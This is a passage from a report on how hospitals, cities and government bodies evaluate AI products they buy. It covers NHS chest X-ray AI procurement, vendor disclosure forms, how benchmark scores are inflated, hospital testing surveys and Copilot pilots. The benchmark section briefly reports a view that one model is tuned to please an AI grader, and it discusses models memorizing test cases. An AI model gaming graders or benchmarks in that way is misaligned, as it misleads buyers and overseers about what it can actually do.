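| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

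Across the whole programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using a tool by November 2024. Clinical staff had little time to spare, especially in winter. Every network received queries from unsuccessful suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Each trust had its own IT systems and safety committees, so work done for one often had to be repeated at the next.

Suppliers first had to get onto a national list by showing they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Each network then received four to nine bids. Panel members scored the bids separately, then met to agree on a winner. Some panels decided on documents alone, while others also watched presentations. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the score and price for 20% to 50%, and several networks gave 10% to social value or cultural fit.

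Weights that far apart can change which product wins. Suppose product A gets 90 out of 100 for quality and 50 for price, while product B gets 75 and 90. If quality counts for 80% and price for 20%, A wins by 82 points to 78. If quality and price count equally, B wins by 82.5 to 70. In most networks, the chosen supplier came first on quality and did less well on price. In a few, it ranked higher on price than on quality.

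"Quality" here was the panels' judgement of a bid. The panels included radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT specialists, so they knew the clinical work well. Some network leads had bought AI before, but others were new to it. Some panel members doubted that they could tell the bids apart. They complained of too much supporting material, some of it too technical, and worried about missing important details. Some networks therefore asked people to score only the parts that matched their expertise.

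Panel members also said that suppliers had done little to adapt their bids to local hospitals. Some diagrams of how a product would connect to hospital systems didn't match the systems the network had described. Interviewees thought it would have helped to see the products running on local systems. Hospitals tested the tools on past images, and some ran silent trials, but only after signing a contract. A bad result could then delay the launch or lead to different settings, but it couldn't affect which supplier won.

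Sixteen suppliers bid in the networks studied, and only two won contracts. One supplied six networks and the other three, while the tenth network was still choosing. The panels may have recognized the two best products. They may also have favoured companies that wrote good bids or were already well known in the NHS, since some clinicians preferred suppliers they knew. We can't tell from the scores for written bids which explanation is right.

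### What NICE had concluded about the evidence

The networks were choosing among products with very little independent evidence behind them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, had reviewed 14 chest X-ray products for patients referred by their GP. NICE published its guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays*, in September 2023, two months before the networks were due to sign contracts, and advised against using the software for clinical decisions in the NHS until more evidence was available.

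NICE found no relevant evidence for ten of the 14 products. The 11 studies it considered all used past images, and none compared two products. Only one clearly involved patients referred by a GP, and it tested the software without a radiologist, which is not how the NHS would use it. Most GP referrals are meant to rule cancer out, so cancer is rarer and often harder to see in these patients than in hospital patients. The accuracy figures were therefore unlikely to hold for patients referred by a GP. None of the studies suggested that radiologists read X-rays faster with the software.

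NICE's experts also pointed out that junior doctors have to reach a minimum standard before reporting chest X-rays, but that no such standard existed for software.

The NHS programme took some account of this advice. NICE allowed hospitals that already had the software to keep using it alongside a clinician and under a proper evaluation, and it now describes the programme as one way to fill the gaps in the evidence. The networks required staff to complete their own reading before looking at the AI's. To receive the funding, hospitals also had to report how their service had performed before the tools arrived.

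Buying first and collecting evidence later is defensible only if the buyers can collect the evidence. Seven networks had trouble providing the baseline figures, often because staff had to link data from separate systems by hand. When the evaluators examined these figures in 2024, during the first phase of their study, only eight networks had submitted any. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of three evaluators interviewed in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), said many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects. He was surprised that sites' ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which of them got funding.

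### Early results from the NHS programme

The same interview covered the main results of the evaluation's second phase. Where the team could measure it, the AI had prioritized about 90% of the images found to be highly suspicious for cancer. Some of those images will not have shown cancer, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmless images the tools also moved up the queue. Hospitals were more likely to deal with suspected cancers within 24 hours than with less urgent images. The number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the team could not establish why. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

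The evaluators also found that costs were lower than before the tools arrived and that the improvement in patients' health was negligible. They compared each service with the period just before deployment, which is a weak test. Ramsay and colleagues had already reported that some networks were reorganizing their reporting or changing IT systems at the same time, and that some of these changes were reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on. The evaluators could not measure long-term outcomes either. Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* that hospitals did not consistently link scan records to later treatment and survival, and that a rapid evaluation had too little time to collect such data.

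NICE had been waiting for a stronger test, a randomized trial called LungIMPACT. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, said in March 2026 that putting suspicious X-rays first did not significantly shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, although radiologists reported on images sooner. The trial didn't change the rest of the patient's route to diagnosis, so the tools might help more in hospitals that also speed up the next scan. Three months later the government announced £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to The Independent's *£20m artificial intelligence tech 'will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions'* (2026).

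### Whether the products worked

In all three settings, buyers received information about performance before they knew how to judge it. The city employee with an R-squared value, the radiologists with an AUROC and the NHS panels with long technical bids needed to know what the figures meant for their own cases. Expertise in the buyer's own field helped. The radiologists noticed that earlier mammograms were missing, but only after months of meetings and five pilots.

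Test results also had less influence on decisions than a buyer might expect. The hospital kept three tools that had disappointed it, and some cities bought products over their reviewers' objections. Better testing will therefore do little good unless someone with the power to stop the purchase has agreed beforehand what result would stop it.

These studies don't establish whether the products worked. The city study reports that nobody discussed the chatbot's accuracy, but not how often the chatbot was wrong, so it may have been reliable. Interviewees may also forget what they asked a vendor, or describe a decision as more orderly than it was. The city researchers interviewed no vendors, and the NHS team spoke to only three suppliers, so most of the companies criticized had no chance to give their side.

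Interviews also can't show what would have happened if the buyer had chosen differently. To find out whether the two winning NHS suppliers had the most accurate products, someone would have had to run all 16 on the same X-rays and check the results against biopsies or long follow-up.

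## What vendors disclose and how vendor benchmarks are made

Buyers depend on what vendors write about their own products when no test runs rival products on the same cases. Many vendors give no performance figures, and those that do often leave out the details a buyer would need to judge those figures.

### What the FactSheets contained

Some of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had begun sending vendors the AI FactSheet, which comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public organizations. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

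The form has 23 open questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance, and how the vendor manages risk. Vendors answer in text boxes and decide how much detail to give. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, so each government has to judge the answers itself.

Two researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3.

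Twenty-two forms scored 1 on training data. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Ten forms scored 2, usually because the vendor named a type of data, such as past building-permit files, but not the towns they came from. A city needs to know which towns to judge whether the data resembles its own.

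Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Eighteen of those included a measure, such as accuracy, but no number. Other vendors gave a score but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so no outsider could repeat a test or run a competing product on the same cases.

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the product is a chatbot that the vendor tested on 100 questions from residents. It answered 60 questions, 54 of them correctly, and told the other 40 residents to phone city hall. The vendor could report 90% accuracy because 54 of the 60 answers were correct, even though only 54% of the residents got a correct answer. To interpret the figure, a city would need to know how many questions the vendor used, who chose them, who graded the answers and how the vendor counted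 unanswered questions.

Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". If an employee used to spend 40 minutes writing a report and now spends 8, writing time has fallen by 80%. But if checking the draft takes another 15 minutes, the employee saves only 17 minutes, or about 43%.

### Why vendors hold back

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as advertising. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers also preferred to hear about benefits. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that she didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem.

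Vendors also worried about competitors, who can use public records laws to obtain what a company sends to a government. One said it wouldn't put its methods on the form because "that's our edge". Others couldn't answer some of the questions because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and that company had not told them what data it used.

These reasons better explain why vendors omit details about methods and training data than why they omit error rates. A vendor can report how many of 500 test requests its product got wrong without revealing how the product works, and it can run that test even if it licensed the model. It may still withhold the error rate for fear that a buyer will compare its honest 85% accuracy with a competitor's unexplained 95%.

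Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is still useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", so a city could describe its own use and ask what to expect. Another said it dealt with bias through mandatory human review, and a city could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted her agency not to use the form as a "gotcha".

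This is plausible, but the study didn't follow purchases to see whether such conversations led to better figures or decisions. The people interviewed had chosen to take part in the coalition or worked for agencies interested in AI, so vendors outside the coalition may disclose even less. Some vendors may share more in private than on a public form, though. The researchers advise governments not to rely on the FactSheet for technical evaluation, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on it alone.

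### Published evidence for radiology products

Hospitals can also look for published studies. A vendor must provide clinical evidence to get the CE mark it needs to sell medical software in the European Union. That evidence isn't public, so journal articles are often the only evidence a buyer can see.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on every eligible product in a public register and compared the results with a similar review from 2020.

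| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products reviewed | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond the software's own accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers that collected data prospectively | 19% | 16% |

(The last two rows cover the 237 papers in the first review and the 421 that the second review added.)

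Fewer than a third of the products had at least one study of anything beyond the software's own accuracy, such as whether radiologists read images better with the product, whether treatment changed, whether patients did better or what it cost. Most papers measured accuracy or technical feasibility, often on past images.

Part of the improvement came from products having been on sale longer. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%. Judging by the totals, only about half of the 88 newer products had one. A hospital buying a recently launched product is therefore less likely to find a published paper about it.

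A vendor involved in a study may influence which products and hospitals researchers study and which results they publish, though its involvement doesn't make the study wrong. The count also doesn't show whether a paper tested the version now on sale. A product with several papers may have none on the patients a particular hospital treats, which was NICE's main difficulty with chest X-ray software.

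The search ended in March 2023, so some of these products will have more evidence now. A narrower review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, found 16 products with a CE mark for analysing lung nodules, the small spots on a scan that may be cancer. Six had no published evidence. The other ten had 60 studies between them, of which 42 measured the software's accuracy and one looked at its effect on treatment. None of the 60 measured patients' health or the cost to society.

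### How a vendor produces a benchmark score

A vendor benchmark depends on a series of choices, each of which can raise the score without anyone falsifying a result. Authorities have also taken action against some vendors over allegedly false accuracy claims.

**Test cases.** Suppose the vendor of the repair-request tool collects 1,000 old requests and drops 100 because its staff find them unclear. The tool gets 95% of the remaining 900 right, and it would have got 60% of the unclear ones right. The vendor reports 95%, but a housing office has to handle unclear requests too, and the figure for all 1,000 is 91.5%.

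**Prompts and settings.** A vendor can reword its instructions to the model until the score stops rising. If it measures the final score on the same cases it used to choose the wording, that score will overstate how well the model does on new cases. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on one version of the test. A buyer whose product runs at a lower setting shouldn't expect the higher score.

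A model may score higher on a benchmark if it can search the web or write and run its own code. A score achieved with these tools is a fair guide only to products that include them.

**Number of attempts.** The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out what a compiled program does. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in four tries is:

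1 − (1 − 0.70)^4 = 1 − 0.0081 ≈ 99.2%

The success rate on a single attempt could therefore be as low as about 70%. Four attempts help if a buyer can easily tell which one worked, for example by running a program. They help much less with a benefits letter, because someone has to read all four versions and know which is right.

A vendor that uses an AI model to grade benchmark answers can end up rewarding answers that match the grader's biases rather than correct ones. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. He bases this view largely on users' reactions and his own judgement.

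Finally, the vendor decides which results to show. Mowshowitz describes the charts OpenAI used to launch GPT-6.2 as "somewhat selected" to look good. One benchmark was an internal OpenAI test, and some charts compared only OpenAI models. OpenAI published more results in the same announcement, so readers who looked past the main charts could get a fuller picture.

### One model with scores of 70.3% and 100%

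In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. It scored 100% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 70.3% on the same games with another.

In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people who played the same games, not just on how many games it solves. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average person in ARC Prize's human tests scored 48% on the public games.

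The importance of the harness became clear in July 2026, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

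ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, lets a model use its developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing history. The figures below come from ARC Prize's tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores for the three newer models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher score for Claude Fable 5.2, which presumably came from an adapter.

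| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two points with the adapters. For GPT-6 Astra, the harness also affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than with maximum effort on the standard harness.

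OpenAI argues that the adapter's settings match how people use its models in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers but rules out a harness built specifically for the benchmark. That distinction is sensible for comparing models, but a buyer's more practical concern is whether the product on offer uses those settings. A vendor that builds an assistant on GPT-6.2 may have left them off, and its customers would then get a weaker system than the one that scored 100%.

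Comparing scores from the two harnesses can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph, and news reports then compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official harness, without the two settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and acknowledged that TNW had made the same comparison. The newer model scored 62.7% on the official harness, which is still a very large improvement.

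None of these scores measures how well a model would sort repair requests. A housing office's work often lacks the fixed rules and definite goal that the games have.

### Leaked test cases and selected results

Public benchmarks are especially likely to contain cases that a model has seen in training, since developers collect much of their training data from the internet. Buyers can inspect a public test and run it on other products, but a model may have memorized it. With a vendor's private test, buyers have to take the results largely on trust.

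*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that models have memorized material from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks them to fix real faults from public software projects. The researchers gave models only the written description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time, but accuracy was at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. This suggests memorization but doesn't prove it, because some of the difference may come from the benchmark's projects being well known.

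Benchmark makers can keep test cases secret to reduce the risk that developers have trained on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports leading scores only on unpublished tasks for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on unpublished ones with the official harness. A gap like that could arise because the model was trained on the public games or because those games are easier.

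Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent an inflated score if a vendor tests many versions and publishes the best result. Suppose ten versions of the repair tool are all right 90% of the time, and the vendor tests each on 100 different requests. Their scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 94% on average. The vendor can truthfully report that score, but the version that earned it will still be right only 90% of the time on new requests.

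*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers found that a few companies could test several unreleased versions privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Private testing is a normal way to improve a product, but it inflates the published score unless the company tests the chosen version again on fresh cases.

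### Questions to ask about a vendor's figure

A buyer doesn't need to understand the model to ask how the vendor got its number. Five questions cover most of the problems:

1. How many test cases were there, where did they come from, and which did you leave out?
2. Who decided the correct answers, and how did you count cases the product didn't answer?
3. Which version, settings and tools did you test, how many attempts did it get, and is that what we would be buying?
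4. Could the model have seen these cases in training, and how many other versions or tests did you run?
5. How many cases of each kind did it get right and wrong?

The last question matters most for predictive tools, because a hospital needs separate counts for patients with and without the condition to work out how many alerts would be correct given how common the condition is among its own patients.

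For the city chatbot, a useful reply might be that the vendor randomly selected 400 questions from three cities' call records, used none of them in development, and ran the current version once on each. City staff graded the answers and counted every refusal as an error. The chatbot got 360 right, and 12 of its 40 errors were wrong deadlines for paying a fine. The reported accuracy is still 90%, but the city can now estimate that the true rate for similar questions is about 87% to 93%, check whether its own residents ask the same kinds of question, and decide whether it can accept wrong deadlines in 3% of answers.

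## How common in-house testing is: surveys

The best evidence on how many buyers test AI systems themselves comes from US hospitals, because their trade body, the American Hospital Association (AHA), surveys them about it every year. In 2024, 82% of the hospitals that used predictive AI said they had tested at least some of it for accuracy on their own data. The survey doesn't establish how good those tests were or whether hospitals ran them before buying.

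### The 2023 and 2024 hospital surveys

The American Hospital Association sends its technology survey to hospital chief executives and asks them to have the person who knows most about the hospital's IT fill it in. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which inpatients will get worse or who will miss an appointment, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). McDill also reports that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether they worked less well for some groups of patients than for others.

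ASTP, the technology policy office of the US health department, published a comparison of the 2023 and 2024 surveys in September 2025. The share of hospitals using predictive AI built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes and results, rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The table covers the hospitals that used it.

| Evaluated on the hospital's own data for | 2023: any models | 2023: most or all models | 2024: any models | 2024: most or all models |
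|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after deployment | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Nong and colleagues' 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for "most or all", so the researchers probably counted only hospitals that had tested most of their models. News coverage can therefore give a false impression of progress. In January 2025, Healthcare Dive reported that only 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy, and later that year its article on the government figures gave the share as 82%. Nearly all of that 21-point rise comes from the change in what was counted. When measured the same way each time, the share of hospitals testing any models rose by two points and the share testing most or all rose by eight.

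In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about testing their models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% that said they had tested none. For bias, 21% didn't know. The respondents were the people supposed to know most about their hospital's IT.

About 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Hospitals most often named a dedicated AI committee (66%), followed by department heads (60%), another committee such as the one for clinical decision support (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Only 3% named nobody. Involving several groups can bring in more expertise, but each may assume that another has run the test.

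In 2024, 51% of hospitals responded, down from 58% the year before. ASTP adjusted the results for hospital size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, but it could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with good testing programmes were more willing to respond.

### Which hospitals test less

Independent hospitals tested much less than hospitals in a larger system. ASTP's breakdown by hospital type appears to count hospitals that had tested most or all of their models.

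| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used predictive AI | Users that tested for accuracy | Users that tested for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| All other hospitals | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% |

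The gap between system members and independent hospitals is growing. From 2023 to 2024, accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. However, independent hospitals use less AI. Multiplying the columns suggests that about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members use predictive AI without reporting that they have tested most of it for accuracy. System members can more easily borrow staff to do that testing.

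Nong and colleagues also found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had developed models themselves. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers suggested that other hospitals might not test because of cost, too little technical capacity, or no financial incentive, or because they underestimate the harm or think nobody requires testing. These reasons call for different remedies. A grant would help a hospital that can't afford a test, but not one that thinks its tools are harmless.

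The last problem may be common with administrative tools. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, thought this might reflect "a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk". Billing was the fastest-growing use. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. A billing model may predict which patients are likely to pay, and an error can affect how the hospital treats someone who owes it money.

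The survey covers about 2,000 hospitals but fewer separate decisions. For-profit hospitals reported the most testing of any ownership group in 2024, at 83% for both accuracy and bias. But the share of them reporting self-developed models fell from 83% to 43% in one year. A few large chains probably answered for many hospitals and changed their answers, since it is unlikely that so many hospitals scrapped their own models at once. ASTP attributes part of the large changes in where hospitals get their models to decisions by whole hospital systems.

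### Buying from the record vendor

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. About half used models from another company, and half had developed some themselves. A model from the record vendor comes with software the hospital already runs, so there may be no new purchase to prompt a test, as with the AI features that vendors added to US cities' existing software.

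Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy these products "off the shelf", although the products may have been designed for patients very different from the hospitals' own. A small rural hospital usually has to take what its vendor offers, while a large teaching hospital may be able to build a model for its own patients.

But customers of Epic, the market leader, tested much more than customers of other vendors, so we can't conclude that buying from the record vendor leads to less testing. Epic's customers may have had better testing tools, or they may have been larger and richer. ASTP's breakdown doesn't separate these explanations.

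The record vendor's influence on adoption is clearer. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey to study tools that write text, such as drafts of clinical notes. About 49% of Epic's customers used generative AI built into the record, compared with 16% of Oracle's and 14% of Meditech's. After adjusting for size, finances and other differences, Epic's customers were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to be using it or planning to within a year.

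The relationship between experience of testing and adoption was less straightforward. Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three kinds of evaluation each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models.

| Kinds of evaluation applied to most or all models | Share of hospitals with predictive AI | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
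| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

The hospitals that tested most thoroughly were slower to start using generative AI than hospitals that did one kind of evaluation, but about as likely to be either using it or planning to soon. Everson and colleagues think the thorough testers may have been waiting for better evidence, which is plausible, but a single survey can't show why a hospital waited. The "none" in the first row also includes hospitals that had tested a few of their models.

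### Generative tools in 2025 and 2026

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025. The most common use was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Use of generative AI tools built into the electronic health record roughly doubled, from about 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The researchers describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 77% also includes other tools, which the 2024 figure left out.

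Record vendors are less dominant in generative AI. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from third parties and 61% used tools from their record vendor. Hospitals therefore buy more of these tools separately, and when they do, they have a chance to ask for a trial.

Richwine and colleagues report who uses the tools, but not who tested them. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) did ask hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated on their own data, and the 2026 questionnaire repeats the question. Both give "usefulness of generated text" as the example of accuracy, but a doctor may find a drafted note useful because it saves ten minutes of typing, even if it leaves out an allergy. A high share could therefore mean that hospitals checked notes against recordings, or only that they asked doctors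 whether they liked the notes.

The American Hospital Association (2026) has also added AI agents to its questionnaire. For a few predictive tools, including sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans, it now asks whether the tool is in routine use rather than being piloted. The evaluation question is not tied to named tools, so a hospital that has tested nine scheduling models but not its sepsis alert can say it has tested "most" of its models. Asking about the evaluation of named tools would make the answers much more informative.

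### What a "yes" leaves unknown

Hospitals were asked what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A hospital can truthfully answer "all" after very different kinds of testing. One might have validated its models on 3,000 of its own past admissions before signing, with a pass mark set in advance. Another might have received a vendor's report a year after installation, based on 50 patients at another hospital in its system 200 miles away.

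The wording doesn't specify who has to do the testing. A separate question covers who is accountable for evaluation, but every named option is a person or group inside the hospital, so the answers can't show how often the vendor did the testing. The survey also doesn't cover how many cases the hospital used or who decided the correct answers. The radiology department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed could have answered "yes" for its two breast tools, although it had graded most of the cases against one radiologist's opinion.

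For a purchase, the timing of the test matters most, but the NHS hospitals that tested chest-scan software only after their networks had signed contracts could also answer "yes". The survey has no question about what happened after a bad result either. It would be more revealing to ask when the hospital last turned down a product because of its own test, and what the test found.

The 82% is therefore best read as the share of hospitals where someone has looked at how at least one model performs on local patients. The share whose tests could have stopped a purchase must be lower, because some of those hospitals will have tested only after buying.

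### Other sectors and the "95% of pilots fail" claim

Hospital percentages are a poor guide to how common in-house testing is in firms, schools, law practices and local governments. Hospitals often have records of patient outcomes and committees that review clinical tools, while a school or small law firm usually has neither. For local government, Johnson and colleagues' interviews suggest that in-house testing is uncommon, but they covered 19 people from seven cities, which is too few to estimate a national rate.

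Business surveys tend to measure how widely companies use AI or whether it has paid off. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, cites a survey of 1,303 people by the research firm Gartner, in which 22% of organizations had spread AI across several business units or put it first in their plans. This figure doesn't show how common testing is, because the other 78% could include both companies that tested a product carefully and rejected it and companies that bought one untested and never used it.

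The best-known figure of this kind is that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences. They counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit.

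According to the report, about 60 of every 100 organizations had looked into a task-specific AI tool, 20 had piloted one and 5 had successfully put one into use. So 75% of the organizations that ran a pilot failed to get the tool into use. The popular 95% failure figure also counts the 80 organizations that never ran a pilot. More organizations, about 40 in 100, had deployed a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

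Even the 5% is uncertain. If it came from the 52 organizations interviewed, it represents about three of them, and the 95% interval for three out of 52 runs from 2% to 16%. That range assumes a random sample, which this was not. The results also came from what people told the researchers, not from companies' financial accounts. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report recommends as part of the solution, so it had an interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

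A high failure rate would not show that companies test badly, either. Suppose a firm pilots four products, finds that three save its staff no time, and buys the fourth. Three-quarters of its pilots have "failed", but it has avoided three bad purchases.

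## Staff pilots of office assistants in government

A pilot can prevent a bad purchase only if it measures whether the product helps. Public bodies in the UK and Australia have published detailed reports on pilots of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts emails, summarizes documents and meetings, and searches the organization's files.

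The reports reach different conclusions. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that staff across the UK government saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Two departments in that trial also published their own evaluations. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, compared users with non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) estimated savings of around an hour a day for certain tasks. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)*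 (2025) reported that staff at one department used the product less than expected.

| Pilot | Licences | Who got them | Main evidence | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government, Sept–Dec 2024 | 20,000 in 12 organizations | Varied by department | 7,115 survey replies | None | 26 minutes a day saved |
| UK Business and Trade, Oct–Dec 2024 | 1,000 | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | 300 one-week diaries | A few non-users, for interviews and observed tasks | Time saved on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
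| UK Work and Pensions, Oct 2024–March 2025 | 3,549 | Volunteers and colleagues' nominees, first come, first served | Survey of 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day saved |
| Australian whole-of-government, Jan–June 2024 | 5,765 or more | Volunteers and agencies' nominees | 831 replies to the final survey | None | About an hour a day saved on each of several tasks |
| Australian Treasury, May–Aug 2024 | 218 participants | Volunteers | Surveys before and after, and a survey of managers | None | Use below expectations, time saved not measured |

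The five pilots overlap, because the two UK departments were part of the cross-government trial and the Australian Treasury joined the Australian trial late. Much of the disagreement between their findings comes from differences in what was measured and who was asked.

### The UK's 26 minutes a day

Towards the end of the cross-government trial, a survey asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service averaged the answers, using the middle of each band and 60 minutes for the top one, and got 26 minutes a day. Over a full working year, that would add up to 13 working days. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

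Nobody timed any work, so users had to estimate the time they saved by imagining how long their day's tasks would have taken without Copilot. The trial also couldn't establish what they did with that time.

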